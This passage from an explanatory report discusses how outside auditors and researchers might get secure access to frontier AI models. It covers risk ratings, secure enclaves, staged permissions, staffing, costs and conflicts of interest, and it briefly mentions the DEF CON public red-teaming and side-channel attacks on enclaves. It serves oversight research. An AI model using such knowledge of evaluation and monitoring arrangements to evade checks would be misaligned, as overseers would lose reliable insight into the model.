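| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief logs in as a researcher | Hardware security keys, a check of the university's security |
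| Access persistence | Not applicable | An account stays open after the project | Accounts that expire automatically |

The last rating looks like an oversight. A forgotten account that can still view a model's internals is a risk, and Hurel and colleagues write elsewhere that lingering access increases the threats for every type of access. The developer should make the accounts expire despite the rating.

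The "high" rating for theft is probably too severe for this request, because the matrix treats weights and activations together. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the weights approximately, but this team wants only three layers and may not need to take any activations away.

If each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment and an answer runs to 500 fragments, three layers over 20,000 answers would fill about 600 gigabytes. If the team instead trained a small detector inside the sealed environment and took away one score per answer, the file would be smaller than a tenth of a megabyte, and the developer could check it before releasing it. Bucknall and Trager point out that the team could train the detector without anyone seeing the exact activations. Most of the case for refusing the request would then disappear.

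### How to let people in safely

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. This works for board minutes and interviews with staff, but much less well for a university researcher if the company is on another continent and the study takes months. They also suggest having AI summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. An auditor would need to check samples of the summaries against the originals, because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI readers and took some time to notice the AI's mistakes.

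Monitored devices can allow many more people to test models. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, members of the public tested models from several developers on secured laptops. According to Mozilla, the developers allowed a high rate of queries and set up the test so that participants wouldn't be banned for inappropriate prompts. A public body could lend similar laptops to researchers it has vetted.

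Permissions can also increase in stages. Bucknall and Trager would give every project the least access it needs and reserve sensitive functions for people who have earned more trust. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, applies the idea by letting vetted security researchers use more permissive models, but it doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation.

Logging and monitoring protect the model but can reveal the evaluator's test questions to the developer. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that keep both the model and the questions confidential.

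The non-profit OpenMined proposes giving the researcher a mock model with fake data, on which the researcher writes and tries out a test program. The developer then runs the program on the real model and returns the results. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer can read the program and any questions in it, and the researcher must trust that the results are genuine.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner, offers more protection. It can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. After both parties had checked that statement, the developer would send in the encrypted model weights and the evaluator would send in the encrypted questions. Only the agreed results would come out. AVERI's test of Google's Gemini had the same aim.

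Enclaves still require some trust. A developer could load a better-behaved model than the one it sells, so the auditor would have to compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the public service, and somebody would have to verify the public service's fingerprint too. The RUSI study also lists side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

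### Auditors, time and money

These studies give much less evidence about how many people could do the work. Hurel and colleagues call evaluation a "nascent" field and note that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years.

METR's work at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of the staff needed. Its study of AI research there took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. One such study a year at each of a dozen developers would take about 330 person-weeks, or a year's work for seven people. Embedded teams of six, like the one METR now has at Anthropic, would require 72 people across the same dozen developers. A country could probably find seven people quite soon who understand frontier models and have no close ties to a developer, but finding 72 would be much harder.

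Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a fall in quality. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and partnerships between firms that each lack some of the necessary skills. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects accounting firms. The new body could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors, but it would compete with auditing firms for the same few experts.

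The cost of queries alone can be a problem for universities. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments could get "pretty expensive" when the results had to be statistically significant. Tests of AI agents can cost far more because each task generates so much text. At an assumed price of $10 per million word fragments, 1,000 short exchanges would cost $10 in total if each used 1,000 fragments, while 1,000 agent tasks would cost $10,000 in total if each used a million.

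Developers have donated some of the credits researchers need. Mozilla reports that OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. That would cover about three investigations the size of the one into the Hugging Face attack, which used about $400,000 worth of queries. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

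### A small circle of experts

The studies agree that outsiders need more than a chat interface and that access should depend on the purpose. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the same people took part in several of the studies. Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 study, and Vermeulen, who co-wrote the Mozilla review, both contributed to RUSI's taskforce. Bucknall and at least five of the taskforce's contributors co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which has 48 authors.

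Many of those 48 work for organisations that would carry out audits or otherwise gain from them, including AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company. None lists a frontier developer as an employer. The paper's case for more auditing may still be right despite these interests.

Google, RUSI's sponsor, has the opposite interest because it would have to provide the access. Hurel and colleagues reject a "blanket restriction" on outside access, but the study's matrix rates only the harms that access could cause, not the hazards that remain hidden when a developer refuses it.

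None of these groups was a random sample. Organisers invited people who already worked on evaluation or access, so scholars who gave up on the subject, or never tried because they had no contacts at a company, are largely missing. Developers' views are also hard to isolate, because the RUSI study reports the taskforce's conclusions without identifying which participants worked for companies or how their views differed.

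### Vetting, publication and payment

Almost everyone accepts outside testing in principle, and the disagreements are about its terms. In a 2023 survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, cited by Bucknall and Trager, 98% supported measures that included outside audits.

Developers and security specialists want to know who is asking for access and how well that person protects data. The RUSI study recommends a mandatory check of an evaluator's security before access begins. A sociologist with one project would find such a check harder to afford than a professional firm, which can spread the cost over many clients. Bucknall and Trager admit that staged access raises hard questions about what counts as research and who belongs in each tier. They suggest that a board independent of the company's own research decide these questions. Harrington and Vermeulen go further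 and want someone outside the company to decide.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* calls for outside safety researchers to have the same model access as a developer's employees, mainly so that they can use the best models for safety research. This is a reasonable aim, but it requires a different kind of access from an audit. A researcher who wants to use an unreleased model as an assistant needs a lot of computing power and may never need to see the weights, while an auditor may need the company's records and only a modest number of queries.

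Scholars depend more on publication than professional evaluators do. An auditor can do useful work by giving a full report to the board or a regulator and a summary to everyone else, as Brundage and colleagues propose. But a scholar's career depends on publishing results that others can check. Bucknall and Trager would require researchers to keep sensitive facts about a model secret, even if this could stop them from publishing some results.

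The contract terms in the RUSI study include duties to protect trade secrets and to report dangerous abilities to the developer, along with a safe harbour for good-faith research. They don't include a guaranteed right to publish, which the AI Evaluator Forum later demanded for embedded evaluators.

As for payment, academics want free or subsidised queries. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Bucknall and Trager note that providing access uses the developer's money and computing power, which may discourage it from offering any. Public funds or a levy on all developers could cover these costs.

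Brundage and colleagues also want governments to help create demand for audits by requiring them before buying frontier AI for uses such as health and defence, and by requiring suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Insurers would then have a reason to want strict auditors, because they would have to pay for the harms their policies cover.
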